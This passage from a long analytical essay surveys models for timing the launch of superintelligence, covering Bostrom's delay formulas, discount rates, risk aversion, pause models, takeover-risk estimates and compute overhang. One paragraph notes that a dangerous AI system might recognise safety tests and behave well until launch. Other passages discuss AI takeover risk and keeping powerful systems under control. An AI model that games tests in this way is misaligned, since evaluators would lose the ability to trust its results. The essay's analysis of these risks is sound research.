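The commenter who answered him thought the rule mattered less in practice than either side supposed. They argued that even someone who followed it should probably want a delay of about ten years before anyone builds vastly superhuman AI, especially if people could use controlled, weaker AI systems to prevent or postpone many deaths in the meantime. They gave only about a 7% chance that the world would come close to doing as much as the rule would justify.

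### Whether 0.1 points is nearer the right rate

In a comment on Grace's essay, Greenblatt says he would accept a year of delay if it reduced existential risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. (Existential risk includes futures in which some people survive but humanity permanently loses control.) Most of this threshold comes from the chance that a war, a pandemic or some other shock during a long delay would leave AI development in worse hands. He puts the chance of such a shock at about 1% a year. If it raised the risk of catastrophe by ten points, each year of delay would add 0.1 points of expected risk. If ordinary deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would accept a year's delay for a reduction of just 0.002 points, because he gives great weight to people who don't exist yet.

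Habryka thought even 0.1 points was far too high to describe what societies want. He would be very surprised if any government accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and he guessed that the real limit was nearer 0.01%. Greenblatt answered that governments already seem to accept large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce by making some sacrifices. He also suspected that people's judgments would depend on how the trade was described. People who would refuse to delay AGI by a year to remove a 0.1% risk may still think it reckless to add that risk to get AGI a year sooner.

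Greenblatt and Barnett also disagreed about ordinary moral opinion. Greenblatt thought it was closer to 0.1 points than to 1, because most people care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age. Barnett thought it was closer to 1. He cited high government debt, falling birth rates, and the fact that societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction as signs that people care mostly about those already alive. He admitted that none of this was conclusive. The debt and birth rates are especially weak evidence, since they have many other causes.

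The healthcare spending is more relevant. Greenblatt replied that societies spend even less on research against ageing than on preventing catastrophes, and proposed starting instead from the 0.25% yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties. Halving it to allow for people's special concern for children gives roughly 0.1 percentage points. Barnett objected that much ordinary medicine targets the diseases of old age, and that anti-smoking campaigns also slow ageing, even if people don't describe them that way. Greenblatt partly conceded this, but still guessed that most people would say saving children and younger adults matters five to ten times as much as letting people live to 130.

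This last guess explains most of the gap between the two rates. The 0.75% figure is based on counting every death as equally bad, and most of the people who die each year are old. If an old person's death counts for only a fifth or a tenth as much, the loss from a year's deaths falls to around 0.1 percentage points. So Barnett and Greenblatt could agree on the death statistics and still disagree about the rate.

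The choice of rate does not always change the decision. If the catastrophe risk is 20% and a year of work would lower it by two points, people should wait whether the rate is 0.1 points or Riggs's full point. But if the risk is 4% and a year of work would lower it by 0.4 points, people should wait under Greenblatt's rate and launch now under the rate that counts every death equally.

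## How long a delay is worth its cost

A delay can be worthwhile at first but not later. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining catastrophe risk each year, a 50% risk falls by 5 percentage points in the first year but by less than 2 points in the eleventh. Meanwhile, the reduction needed to justify another year of waiting rises as a launch becomes safer. Bostrom gives a formula for the date after which waiting another year no longer benefits people now alive, on balance.

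### The basic model

Before AI, everyone in the model has the same yearly death rate, m₀. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, because people have about 40 years left on average. A successful launch lowers the rate to m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. A launch today has probability p₀ of killing everyone. Safety work lowers that risk each year by a fraction g, the rate of safety progress. If g is 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

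The mathematics is easier if the risk falls continuously instead of in yearly steps. The matching continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − g), which is about 0.105 when g is 10%. A launch t years from now then carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt), and people live on average for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁ years.

The first term is the ordinary life people get while they wait. The second is the share of people who survive until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

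Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as E(t) is rising. Setting its derivative to zero gives

p₀e^(−rt) × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁,

and solving for t gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the result is zero or negative, people should launch at once. That happens when

p₀ ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is the break-even rule in another form. At the threshold, the risk that safety work removes per year, r × p₀, equals the break-even rate, m₀(1 − p₀) − m₁.

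### The launch-now threshold

With no safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is 1 − m₁/m₀, or 97%, the same limit as in the now-or-never comparison. The threshold falls quickly once waiting improves safety.

| Safety progress per year | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best wait from 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
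| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that this was a typo and that the wait should be about 31.4 years, which the formula also gives.

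If the risk starts at 50% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, an immediate launch would give people 700 more years on average. Waiting 9.4 years would lower the risk to 19%. In the model, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, but the average would still rise to about 910 years because everyone else would be much more likely to survive the launch.

At a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is eight months, which raises average life expectancy only from 1,120 years to 1,121. Waiting five years would lower it to about 1,094, a loss of about 2%. The commenter who found the typo also calculated that people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years. The eight-month figure is therefore much less precise than it looks, because even a small concern for anything outside the model could change it by years.

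The starting risk affects when to launch, but not how much risk to accept at launch. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people who put it at 40% today and people who put it at 80% should both launch when it reaches 19%. The more pessimistic group would have to wait 6.6 years longer, the time it takes for the risk to halve. People who agree about how fast the risk falls could therefore agree on a safety standard without settling how dangerous AI is now, provided they could measure the risk when the time came.

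### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

With a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait in the model is about 9.6 years, which occurs when the rate of safety progress is between 7% and 8%. Faster or slower progress leads to an earlier launch.

When progress is slow, a year of waiting removes too little risk to make up for the people who die during it. In the model, when the risk is 50%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points. If progress cuts the risk by 2% a year, the first year removes only one point, so people should launch immediately and accept the 50% risk. If progress cuts it by 3% a year, they should wait, but only for 4.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 44%.

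If progress removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, a 50% risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two. The best time to launch is after 1.7 years, when the risk is 1%. The wait is short because the risk falls so quickly, whereas at 2% a year it is short because waiting barely reduces the risk.

A short best delay therefore doesn't mean that AI is safe enough, because the best delay can be short even when the risk is very high. If the risk starts at 95% and researchers can halve it every year, the best delay is under five years.

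These results depend on strong simplifying assumptions: safety progress continues at the same rate forever, everyone knows the current risk, and a launch is already possible. Bostrom relaxes all three in later models, which add safety tests and several phases of progress.

### Whether a longer life after AI changes the answer

One reader objected that the figure of 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have made an immediate launch best at all but extreme settings. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but said that under his more developed models, an immediate launch would not always be best in those cases, even with lifespans of a billion years.

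He could have added that the objection is also wrong about the basic model, where the length of life after a successful launch nearly cancels out, as the size of any large benefit does. If people never died after a successful launch, m₁ would be zero and the threshold would be m₀/(m₀ + r). At 10% progress that is 19.2%, compared with 18.6% for a life of 1,400 years. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait would fall from 9.4 years to 9.1.

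The length of life that successful AI would bring matters more when it is short. If successful AI only raised people's remaining years from 40 to 60, the threshold at 10% progress would be about 6%, and the best wait starting from a 50% risk would be more than 19 years.

### Caring less about distant years

Bostrom next adds a discount rate, ρ. It covers only pure time preference, meaning that people care less about a year of life simply because it is further away. The chance of dying before then is already in the model. The best date becomes

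t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If life after AI is longer but no better, discounting always favours waiting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life expected after AI count as about 33, and the 40 years expected without AI count as 18. Life after AI is then worth less than twice as much as life without it, instead of 35 times as much. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch-now threshold (the highest risk at which launching immediately is best) falls from 19% to 15%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. With no safety progress, the threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

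Some of the waits are extremely long. With 3% discounting, a starting risk of 99% and progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 825 years. For people now alive, that effectively means never, because under the model's constant death rate only about nine of today's 8.2 billion people would still be alive by then.

A rate of 3% is also rather high. Houlden's extension of Jones mentions official rates of 2% in the United States and 3.5% in Britain, but those rates partly account for people getting richer over time. Someone who cares almost as much about next century as about next year should use a much lower rate, which would give results close to those of the basic model.

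### A better life as well as a longer one

Discounting can have the opposite effect if AI also makes life better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. The table shows how the best wait, in years, depends on how good a year of life after AI is compared with a year now, assuming a 50% starting risk and 10% progress.

| Discount rate | No better | Twice as good | Ten times as good | Infinitely good |
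|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In the first row, quality makes almost no difference, because a life of 1,400 years is already so valuable. A higher discount rate lengthens the wait in the first column and shortens it in the others. It starts to shorten the wait once life after AI is more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r times as good as life now. At 10% progress this threshold is 1.23, so a higher discount rate favours an earlier launch for anyone who expects life to improve by more than about a quarter. At 1% progress, life would have to become about 3.4 times as good.

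The last column shows how little the size of the prize can do. Let k be the quality of a year after AI divided by the quality of a year now. People should launch at once if the risk is below

(m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r) × [1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (k(m₀ + ρ))].

As k grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 but never exceeds it. So however good life after AI might be, the threshold can't rise above

(m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

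With a 3% annual discount rate and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 34%, even for an infinitely good future. If the risk starts at 50%, people should wait 3.6 years. The first year lowers the risk to 45%, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. Deaths and discounting reduce the value of success by only about 5.5% in that year. The gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls, and at 34% it is no more than 5.5% a year.

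If waiting is possible, even an infinite benefit justifies launching AI now only if the risk is below a limit set by the death rate, the discount rate and the rate of safety progress. This answers the claim that AI's benefits are too great for any delay to make sense. The limit can still be high, reaching 85% if researchers make only 1% progress on safety a year.

Another reader asked Bostrom how the trade-off would look to people who see no value in a much longer life. If AI doubles the quality of life but leaves the death rate unchanged, then with 3% discounting and 10% progress, the formula gives a threshold of 17%. The best wait when the risk starts at 50% is about ten years instead of 6.7. These people would still want AI eventually, but they would accept a longer delay.

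### Dislike of risk

The calculations so far treat 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people value life this way. He thinks few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately.

To allow for this, he makes each extra year count for less than the one before. The value of x years of life, after adjusting for quality and discounting, is then proportional to x^0.74. He takes the exponent from health economics research on how people value different lengths of life, which typically finds exponents between 0.65 and 0.85.

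If life is twice as good after AI, with 3% discounting and 10% progress, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the starting risk is 50%, and from zero to 1.1 years when it is 20%. With an exponent of 0.65, the waits are 9.0 and 1.9 years. Using an exponential curve instead gives slightly earlier dates.

An exponent of 0.74 describes a rather bold person. Doubling a life makes it 2^0.74, or 1.67, times as valuable, so this person would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet with a 40% chance of death. Many people would find that far too risky. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 would refuse any chance of death above 29%, and their best wait, starting from a 50% risk, would be about ten years. This is only three years longer than for someone who does not mind risk, because waiting carries a risk of death too.

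The power curve also gives some odd results, such as an optimal wait of 3.1 days when the risk is 20% and progress is only 0.1% a year. The curve is based only on the life people have left, so the next few days are extraordinarily valuable for someone who might otherwise die today. Reading anything more into such short waits would be a mistake.

### The death rate in the model

The constant death rate of 2.5% is the assumption that most needs testing. It is more than three times the current rate of about 0.75%, so it overstates the harm of a short delay.

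With the real death rate in place of m₀, the launch-now threshold at 10% progress is

(0.0075 − 0.0007) / (0.0075 + 0.105) ≈ 6%,

instead of 19%. At 1% progress the threshold falls from 69% to 39%, and at 50% progress it falls from 3.4% to about 1%.

A longer calculation has to allow for ageing. Suppose the death rate starts at 0.75% and grows by about 3.8% a year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. The death rate reaches 2.5% after a little over 30 years. The table compares the results with those for Bostrom's constant rate, assuming 10% progress throughout.

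| Value of life after AI | Death rate | Launch at once below | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, no discounting | Constant 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Longer, no discounting | Rising from 0.75% | 6% | 8.4 years | 15 years |
| Longer and twice as good, 3% discounting | Constant 2.5% | 25% | none | 6.7 years |
| Longer and twice as good, 3% discounting | Rising from 0.75% | 15% | 2.2 years | 10 years |
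| Longer and infinitely good, 3% discounting | Constant 2.5% | 34% | none | 3.6 years |
| Longer and infinitely good, 3% discounting | Rising from 0.75% | 26% | none | 5.8 years |

The lower death rate matters most in the basic model, where deaths are the only loss from waiting. At a 20% risk, it lengthens the wait from eight months to more than eight years. The longer wait also brings a much larger benefit than the eight-month one, raising the average remaining life from 1,120 years to about 1,200. When people discount the future and expect a much better life after AI, more of the loss from waiting comes from impatience, so the lower death rate matters less.

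A constant rate keeps the formula short enough to solve by hand. A yearly death rate of 2.5% is also roughly that of a person in their seventies in a rich country, so the 19% threshold is about right for someone of that age who cares only about their own lifespan, but too high for the average person now alive.

### Counting humanity's survival instead of lifespans

Bostrom cites a simpler timing model from 2021 that leaves out individual lifespans. The only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with aligned superintelligence, so deaths from old age during a delay don't affect the result. In this model, the only reason not to wait is the background risk of extinction.

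If b is the yearly background risk, the chance of a good outcome from launching in t years is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)).

Waiting is worthwhile while safety work increases the chance of a successful launch by a larger fraction per year than b. The best time to launch is therefore when the catastrophe risk has fallen to

b / (b + r).

This has the same form as Bostrom's limit for an infinite prize, with b in place of m₀ + ρ. The forms match because in both cases the value of life before the launch is negligible compared with what comes after it. The cases differ in what can stop people from reaching the prize, which is mostly ordinary death for an individual and only extinction for humanity.

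If the background risk is 0.1% a year and progress on safety cuts the catastrophe risk by 10% a year, the launch should wait until the catastrophe risk is just under 1%. That takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%, and about 38 years from 50%. With the 20% starting risk, waiting raises humanity's chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%. For that same starting risk and rate of progress, the basic model for individuals gave a wait of eight months, or 8.4 years with realistic death rates. The answers therefore differ mostly because the models count different things as a loss.

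In the 2021 model, any constant background risk makes it best to launch eventually, however dangerous AI remains. Without AI, some other disaster would be certain to happen sooner or later, so even a small chance of success would be better than none. But the wait before launching can be long, and the result assumes that only superintelligence can ever reduce the background risk.

The model also implies that safety research could backfire. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war may act as if b were 1% a year instead of 0.1%. It would then do best to launch once the catastrophe risk falls to about 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is below 1%. If a new safety technique lowers the risk from 12% to 6%, the government has reason to launch when it would otherwise have kept waiting. Safety research isn't harmful in general, since a launch at 6% is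 better than one at 12% if the government was going to launch anyway. But some safety progress may lead to earlier launches instead of safer ones.

### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Houlden starts from Jones's first model, in which AI brings faster growth and a yearly risk of extinction, and a planner chooses how long to use it. Waiting is harmful in this model because it postpones growth. The model leaves out deaths that AI might have prevented.

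Houlden's first change is to let the economy grow by 2% a year when AI is not in use. The original has no growth without AI, which overstates the benefit of using it. The change has a large effect when AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is just above 1, the planner uses AI for 15 years instead of 37. If γ is 2 or 3, the planner no longer uses AI at all. The effect is modest when AI brings 30% growth, because 2% growth without AI is small by comparison.

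Houlden then considers a six-month pause before the planner starts to use AI, now assuming 30% growth under AI. The pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases Houlden tries, it makes people slightly worse off. It helps only when γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

At best, the pause raises the total discounted value of the future by 3.27%, and when it lowers that value, the loss is around 0.4%. Houlden warns against taking the model too literally, but this difference is still useful to someone unsure about γ. On these numbers, a pause would be a good bet for anyone who thought the most favourable case had more than about a one in nine chance of being right.

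γ has this effect because it determines how long the planner wants to use AI. When it is near 1, people use AI for decades, so they run the yearly risk many times and benefit greatly from lowering it. When γ is higher, they use AI for only a few years, and a slightly lower yearly risk then saves little. This differs from Bostrom's model, where people face the danger once, at launch.

Finally, Houlden lets the planner choose the length of the pause, and assumes that each year of pause cuts the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. The best pauses in the original results included five years and 13 years, which would reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. A lower discount rate made the best pause much longer. Where γ was higher, the best choice in the original results was no pause.

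The code behind those last results contained an error. In a correction dated 14 August 2025, Houlden explained that it had found local optima instead of global ones. It could select a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones and miss a much better one further away. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some additional cases. Houlden linked to the new code but left the original table in the post, so the table understates how often a pause is best.

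Someone who tests only whether a few more months of delay would help could wrongly conclude that no delay is worthwhile. A short pause may give up more growth than it is worth, while a much longer one makes AI safe enough to use for many more years. This cannot happen in Bostrom's basic model, because each further year of waiting is worth less relative to its cost than the one before. If the first few months are not worth waiting for, a longer delay is not either.

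## How much risk a delay removes

The best launch date depends on how quickly extra time makes AI safer. Nobody has measured this directly, because that would require launching superintelligence many times, after different amounts of safety work, and recording how often catastrophe followed. Researchers rely on judgement instead, and their guesses differ enough to change the best delay from nothing to decades.

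### The starting risk

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He chose roughly even odds because several basic questions about AI are still open, and he doesn't claim the figure is precise. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt gives 35% for a takeover by misaligned AI and 50% for all catastrophic outcomes, including seizures of power by people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of "doom" from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that some people use the word to mean extinction while others include a permanent loss of human control.

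The largest survey is Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer to one of that survey's questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

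A timing model starts from the risk of launching AI today, but most of these forecasters estimate the risk at the date they expect AI to arrive, after the safety work they expect by then. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century already assumes a serious effort to make AI safe. Using such an estimate as the starting risk, and then lowering it for safety work done during a delay, counts the same work twice.

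### Guesses about the rate of progress

McAleese thought the risk might have been 90% or more if nobody had done any safety work, and that Ord's estimate of 10% was reasonable if researchers had done a great deal. They had done a little by 2022, so he put the risk of launching then at 50%. He expected that solving the easiest problems first would slow later progress, but that progress would also get a boost as more people joined the field and the systems they studied became more like the dangerous ones. He guessed these effects would roughly cancel, and that each year of work would remove about one percentage point of risk, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

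He considered an estimate within a factor of ten good enough for comparing AI with dangers such as asteroids, but choosing a launch date requires more precision. At a 50% risk, the break-even rate for people now alive is about 0.31 percentage points a year if they value every year of life equally. If his guess is right and death rates rise as people age, they should wait about 19 years and launch at a risk of 31%, but if the true rate were a tenth of his guess, they should not wait at all.

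In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover in five situations that allow different amounts of time for safety work. The estimates are also personal judgements.

| Situation | Time for safety work | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the leading company takes the danger seriously | Almost none | 75% |
| Only a small team at the company does | About 1 month | 45% |
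| The company will spend most of its lead on safety | About 9 months | 20% |
| The US government helps to buy time | About 3 years | 13% |
| A strong international agreement slows AI | About 10 years | 7% |

The risk falls by about 3 percentage points a year between delays of nine months and three years, and by less than 1 point a year between three years and ten. If it falls by a steady percentage within each period, the best delay would be about seven years for people now alive who value every year equally, and about three years for those who discount the future at 3% and expect life after AI to be twice as good.

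These figures overstate how much risk time alone removes. A company that spends nine months on safety also takes the danger more seriously than one that spends a month, and the drop from 45% to 20% reflects both differences. The figures are also uncertain. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a later plan, by Greenblatt and a colleague, for a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. It describes a takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome".

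Surveys about the pace of AI are weaker evidence on this point. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The questions differed, so the results can't show how far opinion has moved. Researchers may also want a slower pace for reasons other than extinction. More than half of those in the 2023 survey thought that each of six dangers, including false information and worsening inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

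### Fast first, then a pause

In his later models, Bostrom drops the assumptions that a launch is already possible and that safety improves at a constant rate. Before anyone has AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know which methods will produce the dangerous one, so safety progress is moderate. Once AGI exists, they can examine the system itself, run it under tight controls and use it to help with their research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and very slow progress after that.

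Here is an example with invented risks. AGI arrives with a 40% risk of catastrophe.

| Stage after AGI arrives | Length | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3 months | 20% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 12% |
| Moderate progress, 10% a year | 3 years | 8.7% |
| Very slow progress, 1% a year | No limit | Slightly lower each year |

The first 15 months remove 28 points of risk, far more than any of the break-even rates require. The moderate stage then removes about one point a year. People who value every year of life equally have a break-even rate of about 0.6 points at this stage, so they should wait through it and launch after a little over four years. People who discount the future at 3% and expect life to become twice as good have a break-even rate of about 1.8 points, so they should launch after the first 15 months. Neither group should wait through the very slow stage,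 which removes less than 0.1 points a year.

Bostrom's own results are similar. In his scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. Even if death rates from other causes fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI arrived, the best pause would be only moderately longer at a 3% discount rate, because most of the safety gains come early. At a 1.5% rate, it would be much longer for people facing a very high initial risk.

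He also finds that it is often best to speed up the years before AGI. He sums up this approach, combined with a pause before launch, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario AGI would normally take five years to arrive, and the best plan for some levels of risk is to launch after only 1.3 years. Speeding up can be best because later progress shrinks the value of earlier progress. Suppose that safety work before AGI reduces the risk by 5% a year. Skipping one of those years would raise the risk on arrival in the example from 40% to 42.1%. After the same 15-month pause, the risk would be 12.6% instead of 12%, so the early year removes only 0.6 percentage points from the risk at launch. That roughly matches the patient group's break-even rate and is well below the impatient group's.

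Another reason to pause late, according to the AI 2040 roadmap, is that AI systems could do much of the safety work themselves. The roadmap recommends pausing when AI can take over both AI research and safety research. A month of pause would then produce far more safety work than a month today. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt expects that AI which matched the best human researchers would make four or five years of progress in one year. An extra year before that point gives people longer to study weak systems. The same year, spread over the period of rapid change, would double the time they have to understand each new system. About as many people would die while waiting in either case.

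A late pause is a good plan only if people can safely hold a dangerous system without launching it. In Bostrom's model, all the danger from AI comes at launch. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* notes that the roadmap assumes, without saying so, that good controls keep the risk before the pause fairly low. If having the system carried a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, the moderate stage in the example would do more harm than good, though the first 15 months would still be well worth it. The roadmap mentions another natural place to stop, the point where people might lose control of more capable systems. But it says that for a company with a short lead, accepting some of that risk is probably safer overall, because doing so leaves more time for the work that follows.

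Irving wants a pause now. He expects the deepest disagreements about AI to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, which would leave little of the sudden progress that Bostrom hopes for. An early pause also doesn't require anyone to recognise the right moment to stop. But Bostrom warns that people may think an early pause was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would do more good. Whether to pause now or later therefore depends largely on whether people could still stop later if they chose to.

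### Learning before an irreversible choice

Waiting can be worthwhile even if AI becomes no safer, because people may find out how dangerous it is. Economists developed this idea for environmental decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that people could develop now or later. Development can't be undone, but people who wait can still develop the land when they know more. Arrow and Fisher showed that a positive average benefit is therefore not enough to justify developing now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

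Suppose that success with AI is worth 100 and that the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 55%. A year of study would reveal which risk is correct but not lower it, and the delay would reduce the value of success by 1%. Another ten years, spent on safety work, would remove about three-quarters of the risk and reduce the value by a further 10%.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 70 |
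| Wait a year, then launch whatever the study finds | 69.3 |
| Wait 11 years whatever the study finds | 81.7 |
| Wait a year, then launch if the risk is 5% or work for ten more years if it is 55% | 84.9 |

The year of study removes no risk, so it fails the break-even rule. It is still part of the best plan, because it lets people avoid both launching when the risk is 55% and delaying ten years unnecessarily when the risk is 5%. The study would be useless if its result didn't change what people did. For example, if the only choice after a year were to launch or never build AI, and never building it were worth 5, people would launch even at 55%.

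The comparison with wild land is imperfect because people who die while waiting for AI never get its benefits. Leaving land alone for a few years loses some income, but people can still develop all of it later. Waiting for AI is partly irreversible too. The value of learning therefore has to be large enough to make up for those deaths, as it is in the example.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to a technology that spreads from one industry to another. The technology raises productivity but may be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. Some industries can't go back to the old technology after a disaster. They found that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. They also found that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the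 technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster progress can therefore be a reason for delay, contrary to the common view. Their result applies best to AI that companies can introduce one industry at a time, because a single launch of superintelligence would leave no room for gradual adoption.

The ability to pause can benefit people even before they decide whether to use it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time". They did not estimate how much risk that time would remove. Someone who is very unsure how fast safety work will progress has the most to gain from having the option.

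### A rule for responding to tests

Bostrom adds safety tests to his model so that the planner can learn how risky the system is. When AGI arrives, the planner considers risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Safety work then proceeds through the same stages as before. Each time it has reduced the risk by another 20%, researchers run a test. The probability that the system fails equals its remaining risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five on average.

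If we ignore the safety work between tests, passing one test would lower the planner's average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second pass would lower it to 12%. Failing the first test would raise it to 80%. The tests quickly separate very dangerous systems from moderately safe ones, but finer distinctions would take many tests. For example, a system with a 10% risk passes only slightly more often than one with a 20% risk.

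The best plan in this model is to launch soon after a run of passed tests and keep working after a run of failures, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. This usually leads to a launch within a year or two if the system was not very risky to begin with, and to a longer wait if it was very risky. A planner with tests sometimes launches earlier, and sometimes at a lower risk, than one who starts equally uncertain but has no tests. The percentage gain in expected well-being is small, which Bostrom attributes partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive. He adds that real tests could help researchers decide what to work on next.

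The model depends on dangerous systems failing tests. A system that could recognise a test might behave well until launch, in which case even a long run of passes would be weak evidence of safety. Repeated tests may also share a blind spot, so ten passes might not be much better evidence than one. Either problem would lead the planner to launch too early. Bostrom also points out that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

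Some proposals for a halt set a condition for ending it instead of a date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stop the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. Such a rule needs a standard for "safely". In Bostrom's model, the standard is met when further work and testing would no longer be worth the wait, and the remaining risk may still be considerable at that point.

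### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A delay could even make AI more dangerous if progress in chips and algorithms builds up during a pause and allows a sudden leap afterwards. Bostrom thinks such a leap could be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have missed the chance to adapt to the systems in between. He warns that in an extreme case, superintelligence might eventually run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could control who built it.

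On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt estimated that training Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a little over 1,000 times as much computing power as training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. That means training computing power roughly tripled every year. If available computing power kept growing at that rate through a four-year pause, developers could then train a system with about 100 times as much as before the pause, without having built any of the systems in between.

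This argument relies on the growth continuing during a pause. Companies buy so many chips because they expect to train and sell more powerful AI, so a credible pause would probably reduce their orders. The argument also relies on every limit being lifted at once when the pause ends. Governments could instead raise the limits a little each year and test the results.

A plan called AI 2040: Plan A tries to prevent the build-up directly. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the United States and China under which superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment and other problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and track all existing ones. In the discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, one reader thought the plan largely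 ignored the possibility that a small laboratory could find a way to build superintelligence without much computing power. Another replied that it includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. A participant still wanted stronger measures, including penalties for researchers who share new discoveries. A build-up of better algorithms is harder to prevent than a build-up of chips because ideas are harder to track.

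Even if computing power builds up during a pause, the pause still lowers risk overall if safety work in the same period removes more risk than the buildup adds. For example, if a four-year pause lowers the risk from 20% to 15%, but the leap in capabilities afterwards adds three points, the net reduction is two points, or half a point a year. That is roughly the break-even rate for people now alive who value every year of life equally, and well below the break-even rate for more impatient people.

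### Other dangers while waiting

McAleese distinguishes "state risks", which build up for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable position, from "step risks", which come with a single event. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are state risks, while the launch of superintelligence is a step risk. Delay gives people time to reduce the step risk but prolongs their exposure to the state risks.

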